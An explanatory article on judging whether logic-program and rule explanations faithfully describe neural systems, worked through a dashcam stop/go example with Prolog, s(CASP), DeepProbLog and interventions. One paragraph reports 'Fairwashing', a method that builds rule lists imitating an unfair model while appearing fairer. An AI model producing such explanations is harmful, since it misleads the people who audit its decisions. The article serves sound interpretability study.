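# Judging whether executable rules and logic programs faithfully explain a neural system

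## What a rule or logic-program explanation shows

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes Prolog as arguably the most prominent language in the field. Some AI systems use a logic program, or a plainer list of rules, to explain a decision that a neural network helped make. The network's own computation is a long series of multiplications and additions on unlabeled numbers, so a person who reads through it learns little. A logic program has named statements and short rules, so a reader can follow it from input to output and can also run it.

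Researchers extract some of these programs from a trained network, as a compact description of what the network does. Other programs are part of the system itself, where a network turns an image into named statements and the program turns those statements into a decision. Language models also write programs from ordinary text, such as a regulation, for a rule engine to run. The steps look equally clear in all three cases, but how much they explain depends on things the steps don't show.

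### A two-rule program

Consider a car that must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", so the rules `stop :- pedestrian.` and `stop :- red_light.` mean that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A rule's head is to the left of the sign, and its body is to the right. The words `stop`, `pedestrian` and `red_light` are symbols, named statements that are true or false of a given input. A fact, such as `red_light.`, is a rule without a body and holds unconditionally. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use these two conditions as a running example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, in a simplified version of a task built on real dashcam images.

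A computer can derive conclusions from such a program in either direction. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes the forward procedure: start from the facts, add the head of every rule whose body is true, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. From the single fact `red_light`, the set of true statements grows from {red_light} to {red_light, stop} and then stays the same. Prolog works backwards from a query. For the query `stop`, it tries the first rule, which fails because there is no fact `pedestrian`, and then the second, which succeeds. If both rules had failed, the usual convention would count `stop` as false, and the car would keep driving.

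The facts have to come from somewhere. In the system that Marconato and colleagues describe, a neural network called the concept extractor turns the image into values for the symbols, and an inference layer applies the rules to those values. For one image their extractor gives `red_light` a probability of 0.9, `pedestrian` 0.2 and `green_light` 0.1. Suppose the system treats a symbol as true above 0.5. Then `red_light` becomes a fact, the other two do not, and the program derives `stop`. The record of that derivation is the trace:

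```
stop :-
    red_light.     % fact: network output 0.9, threshold 0.5
```

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) defines a printed trace of this sort for s(CASP), a rule engine that works backwards from a question, as Prolog does. The trace lists, in order, only the statements on the path of the successful proof. This keeps it short, but it also means that the 0.2 for `pedestrian` is missing from the example, although a safety engineer might like to see it.

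### When the derivation is right and the explanation misleads

This trace is logically valid, since `stop` follows from `red_light`, but it can still be a false explanation of why the car braked.

The program may not have made the decision. Marconato and colleagues discuss the semantic loss, a training method that uses the rules only to penalize the network when its symbols contradict the correct action. After training, the network outputs the action directly, without using the rules. An engineer could still take the network's value for `red_light`, run the two rules and print the trace above next to the action. The derivation would be valid, but the car would have braked because of whatever moved the network's action output, perhaps the brake lights of the car in front. Saying that the network "contains" the rules has content only once somebody has fixed which activity stands for which symbol.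 As d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, without a principled way of matching neurons to symbols, every network represents every possible body of logical knowledge.

It is also possible that the program did determine the action, but `red_light` fired because of a pedestrian. Developers usually train the concept extractor only on correct actions, without labels for the symbols. Because the rules for red lights and pedestrians both make the car stop, a network that outputs `red_light` whenever a person is present scores as well as one that distinguishes the two. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The car stops when it should, but the trace gives a red light as the reason on a street that has none. This becomes harmful when somebody reuses the symbols with different rules. Suppose an emergency vehicle uses the same network, with a rule that it may proceed in an emergency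 if there is no pedestrian. If a person is in the road during an emergency, the network outputs `red_light` but not `pedestrian`, and the vehicle drives on.

Finally, the rules may leave out something that matters on the road. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop before the line at a junction with a Stop sign and an unbroken white line. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) includes this rule in its Prolog version of the Code's rules for junctions. The two-rule program has no symbol for the sign, so at such a junction it derives nothing and the car goes through. Rules can also forbid too much. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a wrong constraint may exclude valid outputs, while a weak one lets invalid outputs through. A small slip in the paper's own illustration excludes a valid output. The constraint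 is worded to say that a car *can* move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, but the formula, (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward, requires the car to move forward in that case. A driver who waits at a green light to let an ambulance pass would break it.

### Faithful, fidelity, accuracy and domain fit

Four terms distinguish these failures. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, follow earlier authors in defining the term in nearly the same way, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They use the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation, and suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination.

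Fidelity is a count. For a program $P$ extracted from a network $f$, and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is the share on which the two give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[P(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the output is correct. Replacing $f(x_i)$ in the formula with the right answer $y_i$ gives the program's accuracy. Some papers use "fidelity" where others use "faithfulness", so it helps to look for the formula.

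Domain fit is how well the assumptions in the program's rules and logic match the facts of the field where people use the program. No formula measures it, so someone who knows that field has to judge it.

None of the four guarantees another. In each case below exactly one of them fails and the other three hold.

| Case | Faithful | Fidelity | Accuracy | Domain fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network chooses the action straight from the image. The program, run alongside, agrees with it on every test image, and both are right. | no | high | high | good |
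| By day the network computes exactly the two rules. By night a faulty part takes over and never brakes. The trace explains a daytime stop, and the program would be right at any hour. | yes, for that stop | low | high | good |
| The program decides, but the concept extractor misses pedestrians in dark clothes. | yes | high | low | good |
| The program decides and is right on every test image, all of them from streets without Stop signs. | yes | high | high | poor |

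The night-time case needs a qualification. A program that correctly describes the network's process on every input must also match its output on every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg count a differing decision as proof that an explanation is unfaithful. But people ask for explanations of single decisions, and a trace can be faithful to one decision even if the program differs from the network on other inputs.

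People far more often make the opposite inference, from high fidelity to faithfulness, and the evidence is against it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how closely pairs of models agreed in their answers and, by removing sentences one at a time, how closely they agreed on which sentences mattered. The median agreement (a squared correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for the effect of the sentences. The gap narrowed after accounting for the right answer and reversed where both models were correct, so some of it reflects models giving the same answer because both are right. The study compared networks with each other, not with programs, but a program can also match a network's output while relying on different parts of the input. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji,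 Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that uses this to deceive, by searching for rule lists that closely imitate an unfair model but look considerably fairer.

High fidelity to a network does not guarantee accurate predictions either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in those predictions, but only 67 per cent of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in actual costs and a linear formula fitted directly to the data accounted for 78 per cent, so the formula fitted to the network had lost the network's advantage over a simple linear model.

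### What running the program adds

An explanation in ordinary prose could fail in all the same ways, but a sceptic can test a program by running and editing it. With two symbols, a tester can run all four possible inputs and see that the program derives `stop` in three of them. Deleting the fact `red_light` from the dashcam example removes `stop`, which confirms that the derivation depended on that fact. The tester can also add a rule, `stop :- stop_sign.`, and rerun the old images to see which decisions change. Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, where an s(CASP) program selects the actions of a simulated drone. They can add a constraint, such as not spraying a garden bed while a person is near it, without retraining anything.

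Prose explanations can't be tested this directly. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. They count the reasoning as faithful only if it causes the action, so that replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" makes the car turn right. On 200 driving scenes, they compared one model before and after further training and found that its planned path often improved even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

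Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave language models the same task as a Prolog interpreter, which was to decide whether a statement followed from a program, in chains of up to 22 steps. The interpreter solves even the largest of these programs in half a second. At the greatest depth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered "not provable" 84 times, but only 34 of its explanations named the missing fact, and 21 cited as missing facts that the program could prove. OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, so some of the errors may come from the summary, but that doesn't help a reader who has only the summary.

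Editing a program changes the system's behaviour only if the program is part of the system. If the program is a description extracted from a network, editing it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

### Where the trace stops

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls a symbolic trace faithful by construction, unlike a language model's explanation of itself, which may be produced after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to the phrase because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified. The two views are compatible if "faithful by construction" is applied only to the part of the process that the construction guarantees. If the output can reach the brakes only through the rules, the trace describes how the rules were applied, but not what happened before they received their facts.

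Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a position paper from a workshop that the French research organisation CNRS held in October 2026. They write that explanations of this kind describe the symbolic computation faithfully but don't show how the network arrived at its symbols. To explain that, they suggest other methods, such as tracing the circuits inside the network. They also hold that a formal guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures the requirement and the model respects the meaning of the symbols.

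Their position is modest and hard to dispute, and stronger claims in the field should be read with it in mind. Kimbrell and colleagues describe their drone's decisions as guaranteed to be correct and explainable, but their implementation assumes perfect perception and, in at least one task, takes object identities directly from the simulator. Sartor and colleagues likewise assume that the car's sensor readings are correct. Such a guarantee covers the step from the facts the program is given to the action it selects.

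The misnamed red light shows that even when all four terms apply, the meaning of the symbols needs a separate check. In that example, the program makes the decision, its output is the system's output, the car stops whenever it should, and the rules suit the road, but the trace shows a red light where a person was standing.

Making the checks in the following order saves work. The first is whether the program made the decision, because the meaning of `red_light` hardly matters if the program doesn't control the brakes. The second is the trace and, for an extracted program, how closely the program was measured to agree with the network. The third is what the symbols stand for and how to correct them. A program that a language model wrote also needs comparing with the text it came from. The last check covers the program's assumptions: how it treats missing facts, how it combines uncertain symbols,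 and whether its rules hold in the domain. This check comes last because an expert can judge a rule only when the words in it mean what they appear to mean.

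## Checking whether the program makes the decision

The trace `stop :- red_light` looks the same whether or not the program controlled the brakes. To tell, an engineer has to check what the system does with the program when a new image arrives. The system may run the program to decide whether to brake, or a network may make that decision by itself, while the program only describes the network or was only used to train it.

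*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) sorts systems by whether the reasoning happens inside the network or in a separate solver. A system can contain a separate solver and still take its output from somewhere else, so this classification doesn't establish whether the program makes the decision. For example, a language model can report a solver's result without having run the solver.

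### Programs that compute the output

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends a probabilistic form of Prolog so that a neural network can supply the probabilities of its facts. For each query, the engine collects the relevant rules, runs the network wherever a rule needs one of its symbols, and rewrites the rules as a single logical formula. It then computes the probability that the formula is true, and the output can come only from this calculation.

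Marconato and colleagues give it in a simplified form. Let $c$ be an assignment of true or false to every symbol, and let $K$ be the rules. The probability of output $y$ for input $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that agree with $y$ under the rules:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}[(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K]\; p(c \mid x)$$

The constant $Z_x$ makes the probabilities of the outputs add up to one. In the driving program it equals 1 already, because every assignment leads to exactly one action. For the dashcam image, the network gave `pedestrian` a probability of 0.2 and `red_light` 0.9. If the two are independent, the four assignments have these probabilities:

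| `pedestrian` | `red_light` | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |
| true | false | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| false | true | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| false | false | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |

The rows that end in `stop` add up to 0.92. The symbol `green_light` appears in neither rule, so its value makes no difference.

If $q$ is the probability of `pedestrian` and $r$ is the probability of `red_light`, the sum is $1 - (1-q)(1-r)$. A small change in $r$ changes the output by $1-q = 0.8$ times that amount, and a small change in $q$ changes it by $1-r = 0.1$ times that amount. Manhaeve and colleagues use slopes like these to train the network from correct outputs alone. A tester can also use them to predict how the running system should respond to such changes.

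For a system of this kind, the trace faithfully describes the step from symbols to output, although a single trace shows only one derivation. Assignments in which `red_light` is true contribute 0.90 of the 0.92, and the other 0.02 comes from assignments with a pedestrian but no red light. Some systems also use a network within this step. NLProlog builds a proof from readable steps but uses a network's text representations to score how similar two symbols are. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) points out that the scoring inside each step stays opaque.

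### Rules that act only during training

The semantic loss uses the same sum for a different purpose. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it, up to a constant factor, as

$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{c \text{ satisfies } \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\, c_i = \text{true}} p_i \prod_{i:\, c_i = \text{false}} (1 - p_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is a logical constraint and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to symbol $i$. Training minimizes the network's ordinary loss plus $w$ times this one, with a weight $w$ that the developer chooses.

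Suppose the dashcam image is a training example and the correct action is to stop. The constraint then requires at least one of the two symbols to be true, so the sum is 0.92 and the loss is $-\ln 0.92$, or about 0.08. If the correct action were to go, the sum would be 0.08 and the loss about 2.5, and training would push both symbols' probabilities down. Because the car follows the network's own action output, the developer can delete the rules after training, which saves memory and computing time.

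The network can then give `red_light` a high probability and still choose `go`. Training balances the penalty against the ordinary loss, so some violations may remain where removing them would reduce accuracy. Even a network that never breaks the rules on its training images may break them on new ones.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of test outputs that were valid paths between the two given points from 7 to 70 per cent. In a second task, ranking types of sushi by a person's preferences, the share of valid rankings rose from 3 to 55 per cent. Many outputs therefore still broke the rules in both tasks. The researchers chose hard constraints and simple networks, so these figures don't predict how often a car would break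 a two-symbol rule.

A stricter training method doesn't remove the difficulty. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing penalties with explicit constraints in training, concedes that meeting a constraint on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on unseen examples. Enforcing the rule at prediction time does help. *ENFORCE* (2025) compared networks on a curve-fitting task with numerical limits and 300 test points. An ordinary network exceeded the upper limit on 15.33 per cent of the points and a network trained with a penalty exceeded it on 4 per cent, while a network with a built-in step that corrects each output never exceeded it.

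Marconato and colleagues report that, when training reaches the optimum, the semantic loss and DeepProbLog both produce concept extractors that comply with the rules. This gives some support to the view that a well-trained network has absorbed the rules, so that the trace describes it even if the program doesn't make the decision. But the result covers only the symbols. It doesn't show that the action output depends on them, which is necessary for `red_light` to be the reason for braking.

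The trace therefore faithfully describes only a separate run of the rules. An engineer can change this by discarding the action output and letting the rules compute the action from the network's symbols. The trace would then faithfully describe a different system, whose accuracy would need to be measured again.

### Rules that also correct the symbols

Abductive learning uses the program both in training and at prediction. *Abduction* means reasoning backwards from a result to facts that would explain it. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the training procedure. The network predicts the symbols, and the program checks whether they lead to the correct output. If they don't, the program lists every assignment that would, and the method selects one of these and trains the network on it as if it were the true label. Marconato and colleagues write the selection as

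$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} \; d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{such that } (c', y) \text{ satisfies } K$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the network's most likely assignment, $y$ is the correct output and $d$ measures how far apart two assignments are.

Suppose the correct action for a training image is to stop, but the network gives `pedestrian` a probability of only 0.2 and `red_light` only 0.4. Both count as false, so the program does not derive `stop`, and the method has to revise the symbols. Three assignments would give the correct action: a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. The first two tie for the fewest changed symbols. If the method breaks the tie using the network's own probabilities, it chooses the red light alone (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) over the pedestrian alone (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), and trains the network to report a red light in this image. That label is wrong if the image actually shows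 a pedestrian and no traffic light. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies which of several acceptable explanations training ends up with.

At prediction time, the network supplies the symbols and the program derives the output from them. The trace is therefore faithful to the decision in the same sense as DeepProbLog's, even if the network learned a wrong name during training. When the program works from a single assignment, the trace covers the whole derivation because no other assignments contribute to the result. Logic Tensor Networks, which score the rules with fuzzy logic, also use the rules at prediction time but can still return an output that violates them.

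### Replacing part of a network, or describing it

An engineer can also start from a trained network, keep the early layers that detect patterns, and replace the last layers, which turned those patterns into a decision, with a program. NeSyFOLD does this for image classifiers. The program's trace faithfully shows how the resulting new model gets from patterns to output, but the original network may have weighed the same patterns quite differently, and the two can produce different outputs. If the car still runs the original network, the trace describes a different system from the one driving the car.

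Which output the program took over also matters. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) builds rules into DreamerV3, a system that learns to act by predicting the consequences of its actions. The rules replace the small networks that predict rewards and whether an episode continues. A trace of the rules explains a predicted reward, but a separate network still chooses the action.

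In the remaining design, the engineer fits a program to a network's behaviour, but the network still makes the decisions. The explanation method LIME does something similar with a linear formula. It varies the input around one decision, records how the output changes and fits the formula to the results. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that such methods show which inputs the output is sensitive to, but not how the network computes it. A fitted program's trace is faithful to the program, but it may not describe the network, even if their outputs have a high rate of agreement.

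Answering it takes an experiment inside the network. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts a model that merely mimics another's outputs with one whose internal parts respond to changes in the same way. To test for the stronger relation, a researcher first proposes which internal activity stands for `red_light`. The researcher then runs the network on an image with a red light, replaces that activity with the activity from an image of an empty road, and compares the new output with what the program derives when `red_light` is false. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls the share of such swaps in which the two outputs match the interchange intervention accuracy. For $m$ swaps,

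$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[P_j^{\text{swap}} = f_j^{\text{swap}}]$$

where $P_j^{\text{swap}}$ is the program's output after the change to its symbol and $f_j^{\text{swap}}$ is the network's output after the matching change to its activity.

The score depends on the proposed match between activity and symbol, so the researcher should choose the match before the test and then try it on new images. MechaRule, the method in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), follows a similar order. It fits rules to a language model's behaviour only to get candidates, then ties the rules to particular neurons and checks them by intervening on those neurons. Passing such a test is much stronger evidence that a fitted program describes the network than agreement with the network's outputs alone.

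### Routes around the program

Some systems run a program on every input and still let a network determine the result. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, present a model in which a network looks at the image and selects one rule from a learned rulebook. The system then evaluates that rule on the symbols to get the output. They prove that with three suitable rules the selecting network can produce any output it likes, whatever the symbols are. In the driving example the rules would be:

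```
stop.
stop :- pedestrian, red_light.
stop :- not pedestrian, not red_light.
```

The comma means "and". To make the car stop, the network selects the first rule, which always holds. To make it go, it selects one of the other two rules that fails, and at least one of them fails for any combination of symbols. Every trace would be valid and the program would have run, but the selecting network would have made the decision. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the selector is simply a "proxy" for the output.

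To discourage this, they add a training term that favours rules resembling the symbols present. On two digit-recognition tasks, the model then found all the correct rules in every run. On photographs of faces, however, its accuracy stayed high as they removed more and more of the symbols, while models that could use only the symbols got much worse. The missing information must have reached the output through the selector.

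The rulebook can still limit the decision. In the photograph task, every learned rule for wavy hair that could succeed contained "not bald", so the model could never classify a person as wavy-haired after classifying them as bald, whichever rule the network selected. Other designs use rules purely as limits. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a final layer that guarantees outputs consistent with the rules, and Marra and colleagues discuss *shields*, which check a proposed action and can block or repair it. If a shield prevents a car from driving through a red light, a trace can explain why the car did not go, but not why it braked hard when the rules also allowed gentle braking.

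Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a system relies on a route around its symbols. They compute each output twice, once normally and once with the side information replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two outputs agree:

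$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i^{\text{normal}} = y_i^{\text{symbols only}}]$$

Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a digit-addition task where the symbols contained all the necessary information and the side route wasn't needed. A developer who wants the program to make the decision therefore can't assume that training will produce a model that avoids an available shortcut.

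Closing the side route sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly. When Debot and Marra penalized its use in a linear model that judged whether a face was young, accuracy fell from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent, and the largest weights moved to named features such as grey hair. On digit addition, though, the only accurate linear models depended fully on the side route, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate. The margin of error also depends on the size of the test set. The paper gives a margin of two percentage points for a score measured on 1,000 inputs, but the inequality it uses gives about 4.3 points at 95 per cent confidence.

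### Editing rules and setting symbols

A tester can make an edit and check whether the output changes as the program predicts. In the dashcam example, deleting the red-light rule should lower the probability of `stop` from 0.92 to 0.20, because only the pedestrian rule remains. Setting `red_light` to false by hand should have the same effect. Reversing the rule, so that the car stops when there is no red light, should give a probability of 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. As a control, the tester can set `green_light` to true, which should change nothing.

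The table below gives the expected results for this image after training. In abductive learning, the program uses only the most likely assignment, so the action changes outright.

| What the program does | Delete the red-light rule | Set `red_light` to false | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the output from probabilities, as in DeepProbLog | `stop` falls from 0.92 to 0.20 | `stop` falls from 0.92 to 0.20 | The output has another source, or the engine combines symbols by another formula |
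| Penalizes the network in training, as with the semantic loss | Action stays the same | Action stays the same | The action depends on the program or the symbol after all |
| Supplies training labels and derives the output, as in abductive learning | `stop` becomes `go` | `stop` becomes `go` | The system takes its action from elsewhere |
| Replaces a network's last layers | The new model goes, the original network still stops | The new model goes, the original network still stops | If the car still stops, the original network may be driving it |
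| Describes a network that goes on deciding | Network's action stays the same | After the matching swap inside the network, `stop` becomes `go` | The network does not use the proposed activity as the program uses the symbol |

If a rule acted only in training, the tester could also delete it and retrain the network. Any change would show what the rule contributed to training, but not what the original network relied on when it braked.

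*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes overwriting a symbol's predicted value from editing the raw input so that the prediction changes. Overwriting the value while leaving the image alone isolates the program's part in the decision. Painting the red light out of the image isn't enough to show that the program makes the decision, because a network that ignores the program would probably respond to the new image too.

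The effect of deleting a rule also depends on the test image. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes that removing a step an explanation cites as decisive should reduce the system's confidence in proportion, and treats the lack of a drop as evidence against the explanation. That holds only if the step was necessary. If an image shows both a pedestrian and a red light, with 0.9 for each symbol, deleting the red-light rule lowers `stop` only from 0.99 to 0.90, and the car still brakes, as it should. The tester should compare the result with the program's prediction for that image, and include images in which only one rule applies.

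Correcting wrong symbols is the most common version of this test. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces predicted symbols with true values, one group after another, and takes the steady rise in accuracy as a sign that the models use them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also sets symbols to wrong values, which should make the output worse if it depends on them, and predicts that a model that bypasses its symbols will respond less to both kinds of change. But a strong response shows only that the symbols have some influence. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections while much information still reaches the output without passing through the symbols.

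The tester therefore also needs to run the opposite test, holding the symbols fixed and changing everything else. If the tester feeds the system a different image but overwrites its symbols with the values from the first one, the output should stay at 0.92. If the output changes, something other than the symbols affects the decision, and the trace leaves it out.

These results hold for the exact version that the tester examined. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) edits and reruns rule-based predictions about events in networks that change over time. It says that an exact rerun establishes what holds within a frozen model, while claims about real-world causes need further assumptions. If a developer retrains the car's network or changes how its output reaches the brakes, the tester has to run the tests again.

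## Producing and reading a trace

If those tests confirm that the program makes the decision, its trace is worth reading closely. The trace for the dashcam image had a single step, from `red_light` to `stop`. Practical programs also contain exceptions, so their traces have to account for conditions that did not hold as well as those that did. Suppose the car may go at a green light unless it has to wait:

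```
go :- green_light, not must_wait.
must_wait :- pedestrian.
must_wait :- ambulance, not waved_on.
```

By default, the car goes at a green light. It must wait for a pedestrian, and for an approaching ambulance unless a police officer waves the car on. The condition `not must_wait` holds when the program cannot derive `must_wait`. At one junction, the concept extractor outputs the facts `green_light`, `ambulance` and `waved_on`.

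### Building a justification tree by hand

A justification tree is a trace in which the reasons for each statement are indented below it. To build one for the conclusion `go`, a reader first looks for a rule with `go` as its head. There is only one, and it has two conditions. The first, `green_light`, is a fact.

The other condition, `not must_wait`, takes more work. A positive statement needs only one rule that succeeds, but a negated statement holds only if every rule for it fails. The pedestrian rule fails because no fact or rule supports `pedestrian`. The ambulance rule fails because an officer is waving the car on, so `not waved_on` is false. If `rule_1` stands for the pedestrian rule and `rule_2` for the ambulance rule, the whole tree is:

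```
go :-
    green_light.              % fact
    not must_wait :-
        not rule_1 :-         % the pedestrian rule fails
            not pedestrian.   % nothing supports it
        not rule_2 :-         % the ambulance rule fails
            ambulance,        % fact
            waved_on.         % fact
```

A reader can check each step against the rules and each end point against the facts without knowing anything about the network. The end point `not pedestrian` deserves more suspicion than `waved_on`, because `waved_on` is based on the network detecting an officer, while `not pedestrian` is based only on it not detecting a pedestrian. The tree would look the same if the network had missed someone crossing.

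The same method explains why something did not happen. Without the officer, the program can't derive `go`, and a tree for `not go` shows that an ambulance is approaching and nothing supports `waved_on`.

### How s(CASP) searches

s(CASP) automates this procedure. As Arias and colleagues explain, its compiler first writes a set of *dual rules*, which define when each statement fails. It treats the program's rules for `must_wait` as the only ways to derive it:

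$$\text{must\_wait} \leftrightarrow \text{pedestrian} \lor (\text{ambulance} \land \neg\,\text{waved\_on})$$

Negating both sides gives

$$\neg\,\text{must\_wait} \leftrightarrow \neg\,\text{pedestrian} \land (\neg\,\text{ambulance} \lor \text{waved\_on})$$

The engine can now search for a proof of `not must_wait` as it would for any other statement. It tries the alternatives in order, first that there is no ambulance, then that there is an ambulance and an officer is waving the car on.

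Programs can also contain constraints, which are rules without a head that forbid a combination of conditions. The constraint `:- go, red_light.` means that the car must not go at a red light. s(CASP) checks every constraint as part of every query, so the tree for `go` gains a branch that shows `not red_light`. If a faulty signal shows red and green together, the rules lead to `go` but the constraint forbids it. The program then supports neither `go` nor `not go`, so the engineer gets no trace for either.

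One answer can cover many cases. In an example from Arias and colleagues, Bob goes to the opera on any day when he isn't at home, and he is at home on Mondays. When queried for a day when Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) returns one answer, any day except Monday, and carries that condition through the tree. If a constraint rules out the opera on Tuesdays, the answer becomes any day except Monday and Tuesday. The solver clingo, which handles each day separately, finds 64 answers to the original program.

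A backward search can also return to the statement it started from. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of explanation methods for answer set programs, gives the example of a manager who sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, while a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. For a donkey aged 15, s(CASP) derives `sold` because the donkey is old and there is no evidence that it is a musician. The reason given for the missing evidence is "it is assumed that 'sold' holds", so the conclusion rests partly on itself. The program equally supports a second answer set (a set of conclusions that the program supports as a whole), in which the donkey is a musician and the manager keeps it. When a trace contains such an assumption, the reader should also query the opposite conclusion, because the program may support both.

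### Explaining an answer after the solver has found it

Most other systems for these programs compute whole answer sets by methods whose steps don't resemble a readable proof, so a separate tool has to reconstruct the reasons. Different tools can explain the same answer quite differently, as Eiter and colleagues show with the donkey. xclingo connects `sold` only to the facts and rules that make the animal an old donkey. xASP2 also states that `musician` is false, but as an assumption. Only s(CASP) shows that this assumption depends on the sale.

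The differences matter more in the driving program. Because xclingo leaves out negated conditions, it would connect `go` only to `green_light`. An engineer who relied on that explanation would not learn that the ambulance had been a possible reason to wait.

The survey covers 15 methods and sorts them by the questions they answer. The table below gives a selection.

| Question | Tool or method | What the user gets | Main limit |
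|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this statement in the answer? | xclingo | A graph of supporting rules and facts, with optional messages in plain language | No reasons for negated conditions |
| Why is this statement true or false in the answer? | xASP2 | A graph that ends in facts and assumptions | No support for rules with "or" in the head |
| Can this statement hold, and why? | s(CASP) | A tree that includes negated conditions | No support for counts, sums or rules that choose among options |
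| Why this and not that? | Contrastive explanation | The rules behind each outcome and what would have to change | Depends on what the user treats as fixed |
| Why is there no answer? | DWASP | A set of conflicting rules, with none to spare | A debugging tool for programmers |

Contrastive explanations show what would have to change to get a different outcome. Suppose the manager adds a rule that no donkey under 21 may be a musician. The program now has only one answer, in which the manager sells the donkey. To explain why `sold` holds and `musician` does not, the method searches for an altered program that produces `musician` while keeping as many of the original rules as possible. If the facts are fixed, the only explanation is the age rule, because without it the donkey could be a musician. If the facts can change too, deleting the record of the donkey's age would also allow `musician`,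 because the rule applies only to a known age. A user who wants practical advice therefore has to specify which facts can change.

According to Eiter and colleagues, current tools can't explain why a statement appears in one group of answers, or why a program has so many or so few answers.

The survey also warns that explanations generally take a lot of computation. Arias and colleagues timed two systems on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of medical rules. s(CASP) took 0.34 seconds to answer a query about one drug, and producing a trace added at most 15 per cent. xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds, but it explained the chosen and discarded treatments in all 1,024 of the program's answer sets, which works out to about 0.11 seconds per set. The answer sets differed in treatments unrelated to the query, and s(CASP) was faster here because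 it never had to compute the irrelevant answers.

### When another trace is just as valid

If an image shows both a pedestrian and a red light, `stop` has two valid traces. An engine that halts at the first proof will print only the trace that uses whichever rule comes first in the program. A passenger who reads that the car stopped for a pedestrian may expect it to move once the person has crossed, although the light is still red.

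Arias and colleagues give a medical example, in which a program recommends a lens implant for a patient named Peter and rules out laser surgery. The program could rule out surgery either because Peter is short of money or because he is to have corrective lenses, but s(CASP) prints only the first reason. The second would have been less informative because it is circular, since the program recommends corrective lenses only if the patient is not having laser surgery. If Peter had rich parents, the program would allow either treatment, so his lack of money was decisive, but a reader can't tell that from the trace.

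Deleting a fact cited in a trace and running the program again always shows whether the conclusion depended on that fact. Another way to check is to ask for every trace. s(CASP) can return further proofs on request, but its dual rules skip some alternative reasons for negated statements to save time, so its list of traces may be incomplete.

### Conditions that were not needed

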